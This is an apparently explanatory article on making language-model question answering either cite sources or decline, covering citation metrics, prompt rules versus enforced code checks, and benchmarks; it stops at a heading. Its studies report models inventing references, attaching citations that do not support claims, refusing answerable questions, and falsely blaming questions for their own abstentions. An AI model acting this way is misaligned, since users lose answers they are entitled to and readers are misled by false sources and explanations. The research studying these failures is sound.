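# Enforcing Citation or Refusal in Language Models by System Structure and by Prompting

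## What does a "cite or refuse" rule require, and where can it be enforced?

A "cite or refuse" rule requires a question-answering system built on a language model either to cite a source for its answer or to say that it cannot answer because the evidence is missing or insufficient. Refusal here does not mean declining harmful requests. Developers can write the rule into the model's instructions, train the model to follow it, or build it into the software around the model. These methods differ considerably in what they can guarantee.

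### The model, the prompt and the passages

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) gives a small example. The prompt contains, in order, four rules about citing, a one-line document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, the question, and the start of an answer, "The capital of Uganda is". The model should continue with "Kampala" and then the marker for document 1. The same computation produces both the city's name and the marker, and no step in it checks whether document 1 exists.

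The rules at the top of that text are the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's question. In its prompting guide, OpenAI calls these instructions "developer messages" and gives them priority over the user's messages.

The document comes from retrieval, the step that searches a collection and gives the model passages along with the question. A model works open-book when it answers from these passages and closed-book when it answers from what it learned in training. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) split Wikipedia into 100-word passages, retrieved the hundred best matches for each question, and in their main set-up gave the model the top five. On one of their question sets, those five passages covered only 56.8% of the answers. A model can therefore face a question that the collection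 answers but its passages do not, and it cannot tell from the passages whether the collection lacks the answer or retrieval missed it.

### Five requirements and an employee handbook

A guide to citation formats by OpenAI includes a three-line employee handbook that makes a convenient test case. Line 1 reads "Employees may work remotely up to three days per week." Line 2 reads "Additional remote days require manager approval." Line 3 allows for exceptions where the company has approved an accommodation. Suppose that the collection also holds a memo from the finance department: "No employee may work remotely more than three days a week." Employees put three questions to the system:

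- How many days a week may I work remotely without anyone's approval? (Three. The handbook answers this, and the memo agrees.)
- Does the company pay for my home internet? (Neither document has a word on it.)
- Can my manager approve a fourth remote day? (Yes under the handbook, no under the memo.)

"Cite or refuse" splits into five requirements, and a system can break any one of them while it keeps others.

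| Requirement | What it demands | Can a program test it? | A violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid pointer | Each citation refers to a source that exists and that the system supplied to the model | Yes, if the system supplied the sources | The answer "three days" cites line 9 of the handbook |
| Exact quotation | Quoted text matches the source character for character | Yes | The answer quotes line 1 without the words "up to" |
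| Support | The cited passage is enough to establish the claim | No, this needs judgement about meaning | "Your manager must approve extra days in writing" cites line 2 |
| Coverage | Every claim that needs a citation has one | In part | "Three days (line 1). Beyond that you need your manager's approval." The second sentence has no citation |
| Refusal | The system declines exactly when the evidence is missing or insufficient | No, this needs judgement about meaning | "Yes, the company pays for home internet" |

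When a system supplies the documents, it can check whether a pointer is valid by comparing it with the list of what it supplied. Closed-book answers have no such list, so the check is no longer mechanical. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) sets out a protocol for judging references one at a time. A reference with a misspelt author or a dead identifier still counts as real if the rest of it picks out one actual work. A reference whose identifier works but leads to a different paper counts as fabricated, so checking that a link opens is not enough to show that a reference is real.

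Ordinary code can check a quotation with a string search, but *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a work on legal citations, uses a prompt to give this job to a language model. Code cannot do the prompt's other check, which requires the particular page to support the particular proposition and not just address the right topic. For example, the words "Employees may work remotely" match line 1 of the handbook exactly, but a system could print them beneath the claim that employees may stay at home all week, which they do not support.

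Support is usually judged by asking people. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked annotators whether an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the cited pages, ..." with the claim filled in. Line 2 is plainly the right line to look at, but it fails this test because it doesn't support the words "in writing".

A program can detect whether a sentence has a citation by matching a pattern, but deciding whether the sentence needs one requires understanding what it means. *Chain-of-Thought Improves Text Generation with Citations in Large Language Models* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a short program that splits an answer into sentences, searches each for an opening bracket followed by a digit, and sends any sentence without one to a repair step that adds a citation. When all the retrieved documents were irrelevant,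 models tended to write that they could not answer from the documents provided. The program flagged this statement as uncited, although it needed no source. One version of the repair step then tended to cite every document, and the other cited one, all of them wrongly. Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and exempt only remarks about the system itself and questions to the user. Checking sentence by sentence is also imprecise, because a citation at the end of a sentence may cover two claims or just the last.

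A program can count refusals, at least if they follow a fixed wording, but it cannot tell from the count whether they were right. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the search engine NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of 1,450 queries, while Bing Chat, perplexity.ai and YouChat each gave no answer to fewer than 0.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to page layout, because NeevaAI showed its answers inside an ordinary results page and could leave the space empty. A system also breaks the rule if it refuses a question that the available sources do answer, which is called over-refusal. Declining the question about three days therefore breaks the rule as surely as making up an internet allowance.

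For the question about a fourth day, "Yes, your manager can approve it (line 2)" has a valid pointer, full support from line 2 and full coverage, but it is a bad answer because the memo forbids what line 2 allows. This failure fits best under refusal, because the evidence does not suffice for a plain yes. It does suffice for a report of the disagreement, and OpenAI's guide recommends instructing the model to cite both sources and describe the conflict. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, go further with a checklist that covers whether the answer recognises the conflict, attributes each side to its source, and weighs the sources' authority and date. They treat grounding as a relation between the answer, its citations and the whole set of retrieved documents. Without the memo in that set, the same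 "yes" would be well grounded, so a checker that reads only the cited line cannot detect the problem.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually measure support and coverage with citation recall and citation precision, which Liu and colleagues defined in April 2023 for human annotators. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Across the four search engines, recall averaged 51.5% and precision 74.5%. A month later, Gao and colleagues automated both measures in ALCE, now a common reference benchmark, by replacing the annotators with an entailment model. This model takes two texts and outputs 1 if the second follows from the first and 0 if it does not.

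Let φ(premise, statement) denote that output. In ALCE, a statement scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages joined together, statement) = 1. A citation counts as irrelevant if φ(that passage alone, statement) = 0 and φ(the remaining cited passages, statement) = 1. A citation scores 1 for precision if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The benchmark averages recall over the statements in an answer and precision over the citations.

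For example, the statement "You may work remotely up to three days a week, and more with your manager's approval" might cite lines 1, 2 and 3. The three lines together entail the statement, so recall is 1. Line 3 does not entail it alone, and lines 1 and 2 entail it without line 3, so line 3 is irrelevant. Line 1 does not entail the statement alone either, but lines 2 and 3 do not entail it without line 1, so line 1 is relevant. Line 2 is relevant for the same reason. Two of the three citations are therefore relevant, and precision is two thirds.

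Recall gives a sentence 0 if it has no citation or if its citation doesn't support it, so an answer can have complete coverage and zero recall. Neither coverage nor recall measures whether the system should have answered. Under the ALCE formula, an honest "The documents do not cover home internet" with no citation gets a recall of 0, so a developer who tunes a system on recall alone will push it away from refusal. But Gao and colleagues found that returning the top passage word for word, with a citation to itself, gets almost perfect citation scores, which is why ALCE also scores fluency and correctness.

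The entailment model also makes errors. Its verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision, and it has no category for partial support. It is accurate enough for ranking systems but less reliable for judging a single answer, since about one in seven of its recall verdicts disagrees with the human label.

### Six points of enforcement

A developer can apply the rule at six points between the employee's question about home internet and the reply on the screen.

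Code can refuse a question before the model generates any text. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a router that can refuse a question by returning a short stock message, without retrieving any passages. A developer could instead retrieve passages first and refuse if they seem to contain too little to support an answer.

The developer can state the rule in the prompt. The same work has a "guarded" prompt that restricts the model to the supplied context and requires "I don't know" for anything outside it. OpenAI's guide also forbids inventing source identifiers and citing outside knowledge. The prompt in *How Do LLMs Cite?* has the model answer from its own knowledge, without a citation, when the document is irrelevant. Because that prompt has a citation rule but no refusal rule, it would permit an uncited guess about the internet bill.

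Developers can train a model to cite and decline by default. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) uses rewards to teach citing, as its title indicates. Training also affects which prompts work well. OpenAI recommends particular citation markers because they closely match those used in its models' training, and warns that unfamiliar formats produce more errors.

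While the model writes, the software can set the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero. This is called constrained decoding, and it can keep the model from producing an identifier that isn't on the supplied list.

A model's provider can enforce part of the rule in its programming interface. With Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who use its Claude models, the developer submits documents with the question, and the service divides plain text and PDF files into sentences. The model writes its citations in a fixed internal format, and the service converts each one into a location in a document and extracts the quoted text from there. On that basis, Anthropic's documentation of May 2026 described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic does not make the same promise about coverage. It says the interface does not guarantee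 that each extracted data field will have a value or a citation, so developers who use the feature for data extraction must check for both themselves.

After generation, a gate can apply a fixed test to pass or block all or part of the answer. The test may simply look up each cited identifier, or it may compare every claim with its source. Other software selects among several answers instead of blocking. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. In a sample that human judges also scored, automatic recall rose from 75.3 to 83.9, while human-judged recall rose from 74.7 to 79.3. About half of the apparent gain was therefore real. The rest probably came from selecting answers that the entailment model used to measure automatic recall scored too highly.

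### Instructions and invariants

Prompting and training can make invented sources less likely, whereas an invariant excludes them whatever the model writes. If the instruction "never invent a source" keeps 99 in 100 answers free of invented sources, a help desk that handles 10,000 questions will still send out about 100 answers with invented sources. A check in code that blocks any answer citing an identifier not on the list of supplied documents will let none through, provided that the code works and every answer passes through it.

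Developers can leave written rules for Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, in a file, but *How Claude remembers your project*, part of its manual, describes these as "context, not enforced configuration". Long files reduce adherence, and if two rules contradict each other, the model may follow either. To block an action regardless of the model's output, the manual recommends hooks, which are small programs that run at fixed moments. Some evidence suggests that instructions also have limits when applied to citation. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) tested four models without retrieval under five prompting conditions, and the models kept citing at high volume even where fewer of their citations could be verified.

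An invariant holds only for the cases its code covers, and only while that code runs. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, a hook blocks an action when it exits with one particular code, and on most events a hook that crashes lets the action through. A hook attached only to the file-editing tools also doesn't run when the model changes a file with a shell command.

The guarantee also covers only what the code tests. Code can guarantee that pointers are valid and quotations are exact, because it can check both by comparing identifiers and strings. It can also guarantee that every sentence carries a marker, though that falls short of coverage. Support and refusal are harder to guarantee because they require judgement. For such decisions, Anthropic's guide directs developers to hooks that put the question to a model, and a gate that checks support has to do much the same. The developer can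 then guarantee that no answer reaches the employee without the checking model's approval, but whether the handbook supports an approved answer depends on how well that model judges support.

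## Do models cite real sources when a prompt tells them to?

Whether a model cites real sources depends mostly on whether the prompt also supplies them. When it does, the prompt can specify exactly what the model may cite and how. OpenAI's citation guide, where the employee handbook in the last section comes from, is a good example.

### A citation prompt from end to end

The developer first decides what the model may cite. OpenAI describes three sizes of citable unit: a whole document, a block (such as a paragraph or a retrieved chunk) and a range of lines. Citing the whole handbook gives the employee little idea where to look. A line range points to the exact sentence but is harder for the model to get right, so OpenAI recommends blocks for most systems.

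Each source then needs an identifier that stays the same from run to run. When passages come from a search tool, identifiers look like turn0file0, where the first number identifies the tool call and the second identifies the item within that call's results. If the first search returns the handbook and the finance memo, the handbook is turn0file0 and the memo is turn0file1. The tool prints the identifier above the text and can label the lines L1, L2 and so on. If the developer pastes passages into the prompt, there are no tool calls to count, so a plain identifier such as block5 is enough.

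The prompt then requires each citation to consist of an opening character, the word "cite", a separator, the identifier, optionally another separator and a line range, and a closing character. The opening, separating and closing characters come from a part of Unicode reserved for private use, so they almost never occur in ordinary text. After "Three days, or more with your manager's approval." the model should write the opening character, then "cite", turn0file0 and L1-L2 with separators between them, then the closing character.

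The rest of the prompt instructs the model to put citations after punctuation, cite only sources that directly support the text, and never invent an identifier or line range that the tool did not return. The rule against invented identifiers is only an instruction, like the rule about punctuation.

Once the model has finished, a parser searches the answer for the special characters and extracts the identifiers and line ranges, so that the application can turn them into links or remove them. The parser recognises an identifier only by its format. If the model writes turn0file7 after a search that returned two files, the parser still extracts it. To catch the invented identifier, the application must look it up separately in the list of supplied sources. OpenAI tells developers to validate the result before users see it, but they have to write that check themselves.

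| Step | Carried out by | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the sources into units and number them | Code, before the model writes | Two passages share an identifier |
| Write citations in the agreed syntax | The model, on instruction | A bare "turn0file0" appears in the answer |
| Cite only identifiers that the tool returned | The model, on instruction | The answer cites turn0file7 |
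| Cite only sources that support the text | The model, on instruction | A claim about home internet cites the handbook |
| Find the citations in the answer | Code (the parser) | A citation without its closing character stays in the text |
| Look up each identifier | Code, if the developer adds it | The user gets a link that leads nowhere |

The advice to use markers close to those in OpenAI's training data concerns the second row. A model gives a high probability to each piece of a sequence that appeared in many of its training answers. With a custom format, it has to reproduce an unfamiliar pattern from a description in the prompt while also working out the answer. OpenAI expects the most errors at low reasoning effort, when the model has little chance to correct a mistake, and on complex tasks, which use up the reasoning. OpenAI gives no error rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

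### Demanding references without supplying any

If a prompt demands references but contains no documents, the model works closed-book, as ChatGPT did for the lawyers who filed briefs citing invented cases.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, from March 2026, put 144 questions of the type "What evidence supports ...?" to Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B. The questions came equally from six groups of fields, among them medicine, the humanities and software engineering. For each one, the model had to write an academic paragraph and a reference list with titles, authors, venues, years and DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications). There were five versions of the prompt:

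- The baseline asked for five references.
- The "temporal" version added a window of publication years ending in 2025.
- The "survey" version asked for a review of several approaches with eight references.
- The "non-disclosure" version told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents.
- The last version combined all three constraints.

The models produced 17,443 references. A program looked each one up in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two databases of scholarly publications, and scored the candidates it found:

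s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

The variables t, a, y and v measure how well the title, authors, year and venue match, each from 0 to 1. A reference that scored 0.85 or above counted as existing, one below 0.60 as fabricated, and one in between as unresolved. For example, a reference with a real title and the right year but entirely wrong authors and venue would score 0.75 and count as unresolved.

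| Share of references that exist | Baseline | Temporal | Survey | Non-disclosure | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

No model's existence rate exceeded 47.5% under any prompt, yet the output looked right apart from some missing DOIs. With the year window in place, only 0.1% of GPT-4o's references fell outside the required years, and a check on format alone would have passed nearly all of them, but the program could confirm only 1.9% as real.

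The program left between 36% and 61% of references unresolved, depending on the model and the prompt. A small manual audit of 100 references suggests that many of these were fabricated, rather than real works with a few wrong details. Of the 35 audited references that the program had left unresolved, 16 were fabricated, 4 existed, and people could not settle the other 15. Dividing all unresolved references in those proportions raises the highest existence rate to 52% and puts fabrication between 33% and 75%.

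*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) also reports that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Davis and Mahmoud generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, a small sample that includes newer models. Prompts without constraints more often produced unsupported conceptual claims than fabricated references. Removing the citation requirement therefore replaces an error that a database lookup can often catch with one that it can't, so the text is still unreliable.

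The big drops in existence rate came when the prompt restricted the model to recent literature, which it had probably seen little of in training. Naser (2026) tested ten models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, and every one fabricated more when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Strictness alone cannot explain the changes in existence rate, since Claude Sonnet's rate went up when the survey prompt asked for more references.

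Naser's headline rates of 11.4% to 56.8% hallucinated references count near matches as hallucinated, although an automated web check found 71 of 75 such references to be real. If near matches count as real, the range is 9.3% to 23.8%. This is much lower than in the four-model study, but the rates are not directly comparable because the questions, models and thresholds all differ.

### Why the demand leads to invention

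References list surnames, a year, a title and a journal in a fixed order. A model's training data contains a vast number of references in this format, but it may contain the details of any particular paper only once or twice. When a prompt demands five references, the model is very likely to write a fifth even if it can't recall a fifth real paper. It can format that reference correctly and still fill it with plausible details that may be false.

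The errors fit this account. The fabricated references in the four-model study paired real journals with titles those journals never published, and combined surnames from the right research area into new author lists. Some titles were close paraphrases of real ones. Each part looked plausible by itself, but the full reference matched no actual work. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) constrained closed-book references to a schema with five fields (title, authors, venue, year and DOI). Such a schema can guarantee that a field is present but not that its contents are correct, and the author field was the least accurate for every model.

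Naser also ran a control in which the models got the same topics without a request for references. A deliberately strict parser found no formal references in their 3,030 answers. Naser ran the prompts that did ask for references three times. References that a model produced in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it produced in at least two. One would expect this if models recall real references and make up the others afresh each time.

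The model could stop at three references and report that it has no more. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* summarises OpenAI's explanation for why models rarely do this: training and evaluation reward confident answers and punish hedging.

A developer might add "give only references that you know exist" to the prompt, but models are bad at judging whether a reference exists. *GhostCite* (2026) tested eight models on 50 valid and 50 invalid references. GPT-5 judged 36 of the 100 correctly, which is worse than chance. The best model, ERNIE, judged 56 correctly, but it rejected 44 of the valid references along with all the invalid ones.

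### Choosing among supplied documents

Models do far better when they only have to pick from documents they are given. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) gave 18 models about 20 documents per question. The prompt included three worked examples and instructed the models to append document numbers to their answers. To separate citation errors from wrong answers, they measured the share of necessary documents that a model cited when its answer was correct. They also capped the number of citations that counted, so a model could not score well by citing everything.

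On the two question sets where one document suffices, GPT-5.2 scored 100%, and every model with more than 3 billion parameters scored above 95%. The smallest Llama model scored 41% and 45%. Scores were lower on the other two sets, where the answer depends on several documents. GPT-5.2 scored 87.0% and 93.8% on these. For example, one document may state that Kinshasa is the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model asked when there was a coup in the capital tends to cite the document with the date and omit the one that identifies the capital.

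Buchmann and Gurevych sort the failures into too few citations and wrong citations. An invented document number would count as wrong, so inventions must have been rare on the simple sets, where scores were near perfect. This is unsurprising, because the model only has to copy a number that it has just read. When a recent model gives short answers from a small set of documents, then, a prompt is nearly enough to make it cite documents that exist, but doesn't guarantee it. The test didn't cover questions that the documents don't answer, because every question had its evidence among them.

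Citation errors return when models have to cite smaller units. *CiteVQA* (2026) has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF files and scores models on whether they both answer correctly and point to the right element of the document. The best of 20 models scored 76.0, and the leading open-source models scored below 25. Models often gave the correct answer but pointed to the wrong evidence.

A citation can support the answer even if the model didn't use the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* points out that a model can answer from memory and then add a plausible citation. A prompt can forbid outside knowledge, as OpenAI's does, but nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model complied.

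### Citing the open web

With web search, the model no longer picks from a short list, and invented sources become common enough to measure separately from real sources that fail to support the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, ended every question with an instruction to include inline citations. An automated judge then checked whether each cited work existed with the right details, and whether it contained what the model attributed to it. These are the failure rates on research questions:

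| Model | Web search | The reference is wrong or does not exist | The source does not support the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | On | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references but far fewer of GPT-5.2's unsupported claims. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but said the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so the models had trouble checking details. The questions are deliberately hard, so error rates for everyday questions are probably lower. The judge agreed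 with human annotators on 87.9% of its content verdicts. In longer conversations, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer turned up again in later answers.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted a web address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, ten models and research agents with web access invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their addresses. The count is approximate because it would include real pages that vanished before the archive saved them. In a separate test that prompted newer models for an answer with numbered citations, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's addresses and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not open. Those figures include real pages that have since gone offline.

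Unsupported claims are more common than invented addresses in ordinary search products too. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten search models a neutral prompt and compared 761,495 citations in the answers with the cited pages. In 30.6% of cases, the answer distorted or made up what the page said. The rate was 12.3% for Claude Haiku and 42.3% for GPT-5. Since the prompt did not mention citations, these figures describe default behaviour, not the effect of an instruction. One small model, GPT-4o-mini, made the judgements, although it agreed well with human annotators on a sample.

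Newer models generally do better. On the research questions in *HalluHard*, without search, the share of claims with either kind of failure fell from 87.3% for GPT-5 to 75.3% for GPT-5.2, both with reasoning. In Naser's closed-book audit, with near matches counted as real, GPT-5-mini hallucinated 9.3% of its references, compared with 16.7% for the older GPT-4o-mini. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, at 22.8% compared with 19.2%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from late 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so today's rates may well be lower. A developer who relies on the prompt alone would have to measure the rates again with each new model.

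## Do models refuse when a prompt or training tells them to?

The tests in which models picked well from supplied documents left out questions the documents don't answer, such as the one about home internet. A good system declines that question and still answers the one about three remote days. Models often do one of these well and do the other worse as a result.

### Two errors behind one refusal rate

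A system makes a missed refusal when it answers a question that its sources do not answer. A false refusal is the over-refusal described earlier. Let u be the share of questions that are unanswerable, m the share of those that the system answers anyway, and f the share of answerable questions that it refuses. Its overall refusal rate is then

r = u(1 − m) + (1 − u)f

A refusal rate equal to the share of unanswerable questions does not show that a system refuses the right questions. Suppose that 20 of 100 questions to the help desk have no answer in the documents. One system refuses exactly those 20. Another invents answers to all 20 and refuses 20 questions that the documents do answer. Both have a refusal rate of 20%, but the first makes no errors and the second makes 40.

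A system can avoid all missed refusals by refusing every question, or all false refusals by answering every question. A useful test therefore needs questions the system should answer and questions it should refuse, and has to report the two error rates separately.

### Spoiling the evidence for questions that models can answer

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started from 100 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage, that all the leading models in their test had answered correctly. They then had four language models alter the question or the passage to introduce one of six defects. For the question about remote days, the defects might look like this:

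| Defect | Handbook version |
|---|---|
| Missing information | Line 1 no longer gives the number of days |
| Contradiction | Line 1 allows three days and another line allows two |
| Ambiguity | Line 1 allows three days "per period", which could be a week or a month |
| False premise | The employee asks why the handbook allows four days without approval |
| Wrong level of detail | The employee asks for the company's average, and the documents cover two people |
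| Request for an opinion | The employee asks whether three days is a nice number |

Each defect comes in three strengths. A model should still answer after a mild alteration, which leaves the question answerable, but should refuse after a medium or severe one. The four models also checked each other's work, and an item entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample of 180. The process produced 1,600 items with one passage each. A second set of 1,506 items gives the model ten passages, of which at most five are relevant.

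The prompt told each model either to answer or to return a code naming the defect, and a refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right code. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest on single passages, at 73.0%, but fell to 36.1% with ten passages. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with ten passages, at 47.4%.

These scores understate how often the models refused. If a system declines the question about home internet but calls it ambiguous, it still keeps the "cite or refuse" rule. GPT-4o, for example, gave the right code in only 54.1% of its refusals. The two error rates leave the code aside, and on single passages they were:

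| Model | False refusals | Missed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models | 32–42% | About 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

Models with fewer missed refusals tended to have more false ones (the correlation was −0.78). Suppose a help desk receives 1,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable. At these rates, GPT-4o would answer about 4 of the 100 without evidence but refuse about 565 of the 900 answerable questions. The smaller model o4-mini would answer about 22 without evidence and refuse about 160 needlessly. The better model depends on whether an invented allowance harms the company more than a needless trip to the personnel office.

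False refusals should be less common at real help desks than in this test, because the test's "answerable" items are mildly altered versions of items the models had all answered. The rates better measure how easily a small oddity in the text makes a model refuse.

How often models refused correctly also depended on the type of defect. When the passage lacked the fact, models refused with the right code in 76% to 98% of cases. When the evidence had the wrong level of detail, no model did so in more than 31.1% of cases. The question about home internet is of the first, easier type. The test is a poor fit for contradictions, like the one between the handbook and the memo over a fourth day. OpenAI's guide recommends reporting both sides of a contradiction, and a model that must either answer or return a code can't do that.

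### Real questions and crowded prompts

Missing information is much harder for models to handle in *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues at China Mobile, 2026). Its 983 test cases are built from 491 real questions in business system logs, in fields such as law, medicine and energy. In 227 of the cases, the retrieved documents are on the right topic but do not contain enough to answer. Qwen3-30B-Instruct refused 6.6% of these, and even the best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, refused only 42.7%. Because all 227 cases call for refusal, the score measures only missed refusals, and a model that refused everything would get 100%.

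The documents are one of two differences that may explain the gap between 42.7% here and the 76% to 98% above. A missing answer is easier to detect in a passage with one fact cut out than in real documents about travel expenses, equipment and remote work, which contain plenty of material that seems relevant to home internet but doesn't settle the question.

The prompts also differ. Muhamed and colleagues asked for little more than an answer or a refusal code. Miao and colleagues also set a persona, a format and rules about citing, so the model had to follow the instruction to refuse along with all of these. In their test with irrelevant documents mixed in, the best model met 83.8% of the individual demands but met all of them in only 26.8% of its answers.

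Miao and colleagues also compared cases whose prompt had explicit rules for handling evidence with cases whose prompt had none. When evidence was missing, the difference in refusals was statistically significant in only 2 of the 13 models. When documents conflicted, all 13 models recognized the conflict better in cases with explicit rules, although the best overall rate was only 44.3%. They attribute this contrast to the fact that a contradiction appears in the text, while the model has to judge whether evidence is insufficient. That is plausible, but they did not assign the rules at random, so the two groups of cases may differ in other ways.

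### What an added instruction changes

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test, keeping the questions the same and adding a system prompt that described when a model should not answer. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including questions with false premises and questions that omit a necessary detail. The prompt led both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain on a larger share of the unanswerable questions, without a significant loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were correct).

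The prompt may have caused more false refusals even though precision held steady. If a system refuses 50 questions, 45 of them correctly, its precision is 90%. If a new prompt leads it to refuse 80, 72 of them correctly, its precision is still 90%, but false refusals have risen from 5 to 8. This may be a good trade, since the system also refuses 27 more unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also counted expressions of uncertainty and caveats as abstention, so "probably yes, but check with your manager" might pass their test but break a strict "cite or refuse" rule.

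The results vary more between models in *LegalCiteBench*, where Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked models for the court decisions relevant to a legal scenario without giving them any documents. The best of 21 models scored below 7 out of 100 at reproducing the citations in the original judicial opinions. For three open models, the researchers then added an instruction that begins "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess." and goes on to ask the model to state that it could not verify the citation and to explain the legal issue without inventing cases.

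They measured how often a failed answer named a specific citation or case instead of abstaining:

| Model | Original prompt | With "do not guess" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 62.7% |

The instruction made a real difference to two models and almost none to the third. Correctness stayed near zero for all three, as expected, because an instruction can stop a model from guessing but cannot supply a citation it does not know. Nearly every attempted answer was wrong, so refusing was nearly always right, and this test could not have detected over-refusal. All three models are small, and larger ones may follow the instruction better.

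An instruction to refuse "if you are not certain" leaves the decision to the model's own estimate of its certainty, which is poor. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, between 73% and 99% of responses were given the highest available level. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best calibrated of the models they tested, and 68.5% of its most confident responses were correct. A model that almost always reports being certain will rarely meet the condition for refusing. A developer can avoid relying on this estimate by having a separate component decide when to refuse.

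### A random word works as well as "Unknown"

Prompts can also cause refusals by accident. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. They used 500 questions from each of two logic collections, all with definite answers. The models were GPT-5.4-nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which are newer than any in the tests above.

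With "Unknown" added as a third option, the models on average chose it for 34.5% of the questions and lost 19.8 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on the harder collection dropped from 61.9% to 23.2%.

The extra answer option affects how often models abstain, but its wording hardly matters. To test whether models abstain because the word "Unknown" suggests uncertainty, Ling and colleagues replaced it with "Triangular" or "Cerulean". Abstention rates stayed within 6.2 points of those for "Unknown". One response included the explanation that "Cerulean" would serve as a placeholder for uncertainty.

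Are these refusals honest doubt? Ling and colleagues put the same questions to the models again without the third option, and the models answered about 66% correctly. They take this as evidence that the models could answer after all. But guessing between true and false already gives 50%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66

which gives k = 0.32. On this simple assumption, the models knew the answer to about a third of the questions they had declined. The other two thirds may reflect real difficulty, and abstention did rise with the number of reasoning steps a question required. A separate check on the models' written reasoning gives a similar picture: in 40.6% of the cases where the final answer was "Unknown", the reasoning had reached the correct conclusion.

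The models' explanations for their refusals were even less reliable. When Ling and colleagues asked whether the fault lay with the model or the question, the models said it lay with the question in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every question had an answer. A help-desk model's reply that the documents don't settle a matter is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that they don't.

Several results limit the finding. The third option had little effect on ordinary four-choice questions in science and medicine. The models chose "Unknown" much more often when the premises left the conclusion open, so their choices did depend on the premises. In the Gemma family of open models, instruction training had a smaller effect on abstention in larger models, so the problem may be milder in large models.

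Although this experiment didn't require anyone to search a handbook, deciding whether premises establish a conclusion is similar to deciding whether a passage establishes a claim, and a prompt that permits "I don't know" adds an option in much the same way. The RefusalBench prompt offered six refusal codes, which may account for some of GPT-4o's false refusals. A developer who adds a refusal clause should therefore test it both on questions the documents answer and on questions they don't.

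### Training a model to refuse

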